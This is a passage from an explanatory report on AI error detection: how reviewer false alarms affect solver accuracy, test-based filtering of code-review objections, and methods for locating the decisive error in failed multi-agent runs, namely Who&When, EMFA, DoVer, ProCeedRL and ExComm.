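| Answers fixed | 80 | 10 |
| Right first answers | 600 | 950 |
| Right answers rejected | 180 | 285 |
| Answers broken | 36 | 57 |
| Net change | +44 | −47 |
| Final accuracy | 64.4% | 90.3% |

The same reviewer helps the weaker solver but harms the stronger one, because most of the stronger solver's answers are already right and can only be made worse. At these rates, review helps only if the solver's initial accuracy is below about 77%. To avoid harming the solver with 95% accuracy, the reviewer would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 30% to about 5% while still catching as many errors.

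The results also depend on how often the solver ignores bad advice. If every correct answer that the reviewer rejected became wrong, the weaker solver would fall to 50.0% and the stronger one to 67.5%.

The calculation assumes the rates are the same for both solvers. The stronger solver's remaining mistakes are probably harder to find and repair, which would make review even less useful to it. But it might be better at recognising a false objection.

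Even the result for gpt-oss-20b doesn't show that its criticism would help a very accurate solver. With that criticism, Gemini fixed 25% of its wrong answers and broke none of its 52 right ones. If the fix rate stayed the same, a solver that gets 95% of answers right would gain only if review broke fewer than about 1.3% of its right answers. Because Gemini had only 52 right answers, the true rate of broken answers could be as high as 5.6%, at 95% confidence.

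### Testing an objection before acting on it

Keeping the original answer until a test confirms the objection can prevent this damage. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, propose such a filter for Python code. In their study, five models reviewed correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 tasks and often rejected correct code. They did so more often when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Both prompts asked for the verdict first, so the result fits Mahmud's finding that reasoning after the verdict doesn't help.

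Their filter runs both the original program and the model's revision on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests based on the specification. If the original fails a test that the revision passes, the model's objection is probably valid. If both pass every test, there is no evidence that the original needed to change.

Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that their reviewer caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and read the whole project. Some mathematical objections can also be tested by running code. For the geometry problem, a short program could have taken a sample triangle, calculated the circle through each group of three points, and counted the distinct circles.

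Tests can be wrong too. RTLReviewBench originally had 120 pairs, but Mahmud removed six whose supposedly faulty designs had correct logic and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. Those six had accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers appeared to miss. In one of the remaining pairs, all twelve models rejected the "correct" design. According to Mahmud, the specification required an output of 1 for a certain input, but the design produced 0 and still passed its tests. The benchmark counts these rejections as false alarms, although the reviewers had read the specification correctly.

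## Finding the action that made an agent fail

A program usually behaves the same way each time it runs on the same input, so a test can show whether an objection to code is right. Mistakes by agents are harder to confirm. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web, running code or clicking on a page, and each result affects what it does next. Its log mixes reasoning with actions and their results. When several agents work together, the log also contains the instructions and reports they send each other.

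Someone reading an agent's log may have to visit the same web pages to learn whether a fact was missing from them or the agent overlooked it. Agents also correct some of their mistakes, so the first error in a log may not have caused the failure.

### The decisive error

Suppose three agents have to work out how many years passed between the openings of the Sydney Harbour Bridge and the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridges opened in 1932 and 1937, so the answer is 5. The agents take seven steps.

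1. The planner asks the search agent for both opening years.
2. The search agent reports 1923 for Sydney, the year construction began.
3. The planner notices the mistake and asks again.
4. The search agent reports 1932.
5. The search agent reports 1933 for the Golden Gate, again the year construction began.
6. The coding agent calculates 1933 − 1932 = 1.
7. The planner gives the answer 1.

The first error is in step 2, but the agents had repaired it by step 4. If the search agent had got Sydney right the first time and still made its mistake about the Golden Gate, the answer would still have been 1. Correcting step 5 to 1937 would have led to the right answer, because the calculation in step 6 is sound and only its input is wrong.

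Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake such as step 5 a *decisive error*. For a run τ, let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with that action corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure.

Which step counts as the decisive error depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps unchanged and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that would make step 2 the decisive error, because a run with no mistakes from step 2 onwards would succeed. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the later steps follow from the corrected one. That fits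 the bridge example better, but the outcome can vary from one run to the next.

### The Who&When logs

Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of questions that require tools such as web search. An algorithm designed the teams of agents that produced 126 of the logs, which have 5 to 10 steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system designed by people, and have up to 130 steps.

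Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

The experts judged what would have happened but did not rerun the agents to check. The guidelines they were given also differ from the formal definition. The experts were told to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, which may not be the earliest decisive one, and to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

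### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three strategies, mainly with GPT-4o.

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

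In half of the tests, the model also had the correct answer to the task. The table averages the results with and without that answer. The first two columns of figures weight the two sets of logs equally, and all figures except the token counts are percentages.

| Strategy | Right agent | Right step | Right step, short logs | Right step, Magentic-One logs | Tokens per Magentic-One log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
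| All at once | 53.5 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 | 20.3 | 6.9 | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 | 19.1 | 4.2 | – |

The paper's main figures, 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step, therefore come from different strategies. The 14.2% is only slightly better than guessing. When the step-by-step strategy wasn't given the task's correct answer, it found the right step in 15.3% of the short logs, which is worse than random guessing.

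Each strategy has a weakness. In the bridge example, a model reading step by step would stop at step 2 if it recognised the mistake, before reading the repair. Binary search can't recover from a wrong decision. A log with 128 steps requires seven decisions, and if each is right 80% of the time, all seven will be right only 21% of the time.

Reading the whole log at once lets the model see the repair, but in the original test it also had to count the steps. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the experts' guidelines. With the correct answer provided, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 6% to 24%. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the researchers had presented the task.

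Even the original results could be somewhat useful to a developer. Reading the whole log at once gave an answer within five steps of the labelled step in 43.1% of the Magentic-One logs. All three strategies also identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure, matching the experts' labels, which suggests starting with that agent when improving the system.

### Results from 2026

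Liao, Zhai and colleagues report the best results so far for identifying the exact step on the full dataset. Their system, EMFA, also uses GPT-4o without access to the correct answer. It starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the information that step relied on. It then works forward, marking where each error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress.

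These searches produce up to four candidate steps, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. In the bridge example, EMFA should trace the answer back to steps 4 and 5, find that the agents had corrected the Sydney date, and choose step 5.

EMFA identified the right step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs, and the right agent in 66.7% and 74.1%. An earlier system, CHIEF, identified the right step in 45.6% and 29.3%. On the Magentic-One logs, the two systems differ by two logs (19 against 17). EMFA did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o, so its instructions may suit GPT-4o better.

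Newer models do about as well without such a system. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the Magentic-One logs. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the Magentic-One logs. These percentages correspond to 33 of 63, 11 of 28 and 23 of 28, which suggests that the researchers tested only about half of the dataset. With so few logs, the results are too uncertain to rank these models above EMFA.

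Zheng, Wu and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of seven small open models. On the short logs, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method on the same model. They conclude that the models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their output. But they trained the probes on labelled logs from the same dataset, so the probes may also have learned where in a log the labelled step usually falls.

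*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a successor dataset, TraceElephant. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset records each agent's full input as well as its output and tool use, and provides environments for reproducing the runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that full records significantly improve the search for the cause of a failure, and that rerunning the agents improves it further.

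### Confirming a cause by rerunning

Some of the apparent mistakes on Who&When may come from its labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the logs based on GAIA tasks and considered the label uncertain in 14. In seven of these, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label 53% of the time on the 15 clear logs but only 7% on the uncertain ones.

Nine of the uncertain logs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, the agents shared the blame. For example, the agent in charge told the web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web-browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

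Ma and colleagues therefore test a suspected cause by changing it. Their system, DoVer, splits the log into attempts and proposes a cause for each failed one. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that point, keeps everything before it, and reruns the agents from there. A successful rerun supports the proposed cause. If the agents carry out the edit and the run still fails, DoVer counts the proposed cause as refuted.

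DoVer turned 18% of Magentic-One's failed attempts on AssistantBench tasks into successes, and 28% on GAIA tasks. It confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the proposed causes, depending on the tasks. It edits only plans and instructions, so it can't give an agent a missing ability, such as searching within a web page.

A successful rerun shows that a change at that point can rescue the run, but not that the original action was wrong. In the bridge example, the planner could have asked in step 1 for "the year the bridge opened to traffic, not the year work began". That might have prevented both mistakes, even though the original request was clear. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same run, and they argue that it is often misguided to look for a single step at fault.

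The rerun may also succeed by luck. Suppose the search agent would find the right year 30% of the time if it repeated step 5 without the edit. One success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit helped. Three successes in three reruns would be much stronger evidence, because luck alone would produce them only 2.7% of the time. To estimate the 30% rate, a developer has to rerun the step without the edit as well, much as resampling compares rollouts with and without a sentence.

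A failed rerun doesn't show that the suspected step was correct either. If the coding agent had also subtracted wrongly, correcting the Golden Gate date alone would not have produced the right answer. Neither mistake would be decisive under the version of the definition in which later steps run without further correction.

Thought-ICS can restart from any prefix because a written solution is only text. But an agent's earlier steps may have changed a file, logged in to a website or filled a shopping basket, so the developer has to restore that state too. DoVer saves the agents' messages and browsing history for this purpose. Some actions, such as sending an email, are impossible to undo.

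The outside world may also have changed since the original run. If a website has since corrected the bridge's date, the rerun will succeed whether or not the edit helped. Running the edited and unedited versions on the same day guards against this. Replaying saved search results works only until the edited action leads to a search that the original agents never made. A complete copy of the environment avoids both problems, but it is easier to make for a simulation than for the live web.

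### Correcting an action during the run

In *ProCeedRL*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that intervenes before a mistake can affect later steps. They observe that a vague search query returns irrelevant results, which then mislead the agent's next decision. The system handles each action in four stages.

1. The agent acts, and the environment returns a result.
2. A critic reads the task, the history, the action and its result, then scores the action from 0 to 10 and explains the score.
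3. If the score is 3 or lower, the system returns the agent and the environment to their state before the action.
4. A model uses the criticism to write a better action, and the run continues from there.

The critic judges an action together with its result, without access to a reference solution or the correct answer. If the environment can't be reversed, it judges the action alone.

The critic helped even without further training. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.1% of the time alone and 69.2% as its own critic. With the larger DeepSeek-V3 as critic, it succeeded 64.6% of the time. The gain therefore didn't depend on a stronger model supplying knowledge. But runs with the critic generated about 2.5 times as much text as ordinary runs, and the simulation made it easy to undo a bad action.

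ProCeedRL mainly aims to train agents that no longer need the critic. Half of the training runs used the critic. On five sets of search questions, Qwen3-8B then averaged 37.3%, compared with 33.5% after standard reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the gain was smaller, from 53.2% to 55.2%, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did slightly worse than with standard training.

False alarms are harmful here too. When Gao and colleagues trained an agent on search tasks with about twice as many replaced actions, its average fell to 31.1%, lower than with standard training. They found that rewriting an already good action sometimes made it worse.

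### Comparing agents that work in parallel

*ExComm* (2026) uses disagreement between agents to find errors. Four agents work on the same problem, and each keeps a list of the facts it has established. After each step, a checking module looks for contradictions between the lists and uses tools to check which claim is right. It sends the result only to the agents involved, which add it to their lists without deleting their original claims. A second module prompts agents to change their plans if they are all trying the same approach.

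The researchers first examined the errors of four agents working independently. In 67–72% of cases, at least one other agent held a different belief about the same fact, though that belief could also be wrong. All four agents shared the error in 6% of cases on AIME problems and 14% on GAIA tasks, and comparing the agents' beliefs can't reveal these shared errors.

Keeping the agents' original claims helped when the module was wrong. On one GAIA task, it confused two units and wrongly corrected a valid calculation. The agents still had their own result, recognised the module's mistake and answered correctly.

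On AIME and GAIA, ExComm raised the average accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 46.2%. The best alternative using four agents, Mixture-of-Agents, reached 42.6%. It merges the agents' work at intervals and has them all continue from the merged version. The researchers didn't report that method for Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 62.3% with ExComm and 57.3% with the best of the other methods. Some of the gain came from extra computation. Eight independent Gemini agents reached 44.7%, only 1.5 points less than four agents with ExComm, although they cost more to run.

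To find out whether agents had repaired their errors, the researchers used a separate critic to review the finished runs. It recorded the step where each error occurred and the step, if any, where the agent corrected it. Unlike ProCeedRL's critic, this one saw a reference solution and the correct answer. The agents did not benefit from that information because their runs were already over.

By this measure, Gemini agents repaired 38.7% of their errors with ExComm, compared with 19.9% when they worked separately and periodically revised their own work. For Qwen, the rates were 61.8% and 57.7%. However, the critic's instructions required it to find at least one unrepaired error in every run with a wrong answer. A system that gives more right answers will therefore tend to have a higher repair rate, so accuracy and repair rate are not independent evidence that ExComm works.

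The researchers also added the parts of ExComm one at a time. On AIME 2024, checking for contradictions raised Gemini's accuracy from 65.3% to 71.4% but barely changed its repair rate (from 32.6% to 33.6%). Telling agents to vary their plans then raised the repair rate to 50.6%, while accuracy rose only to 72.5%. On these problems, most of the measured increase in repairs came from trying different approaches rather than from the corrections.
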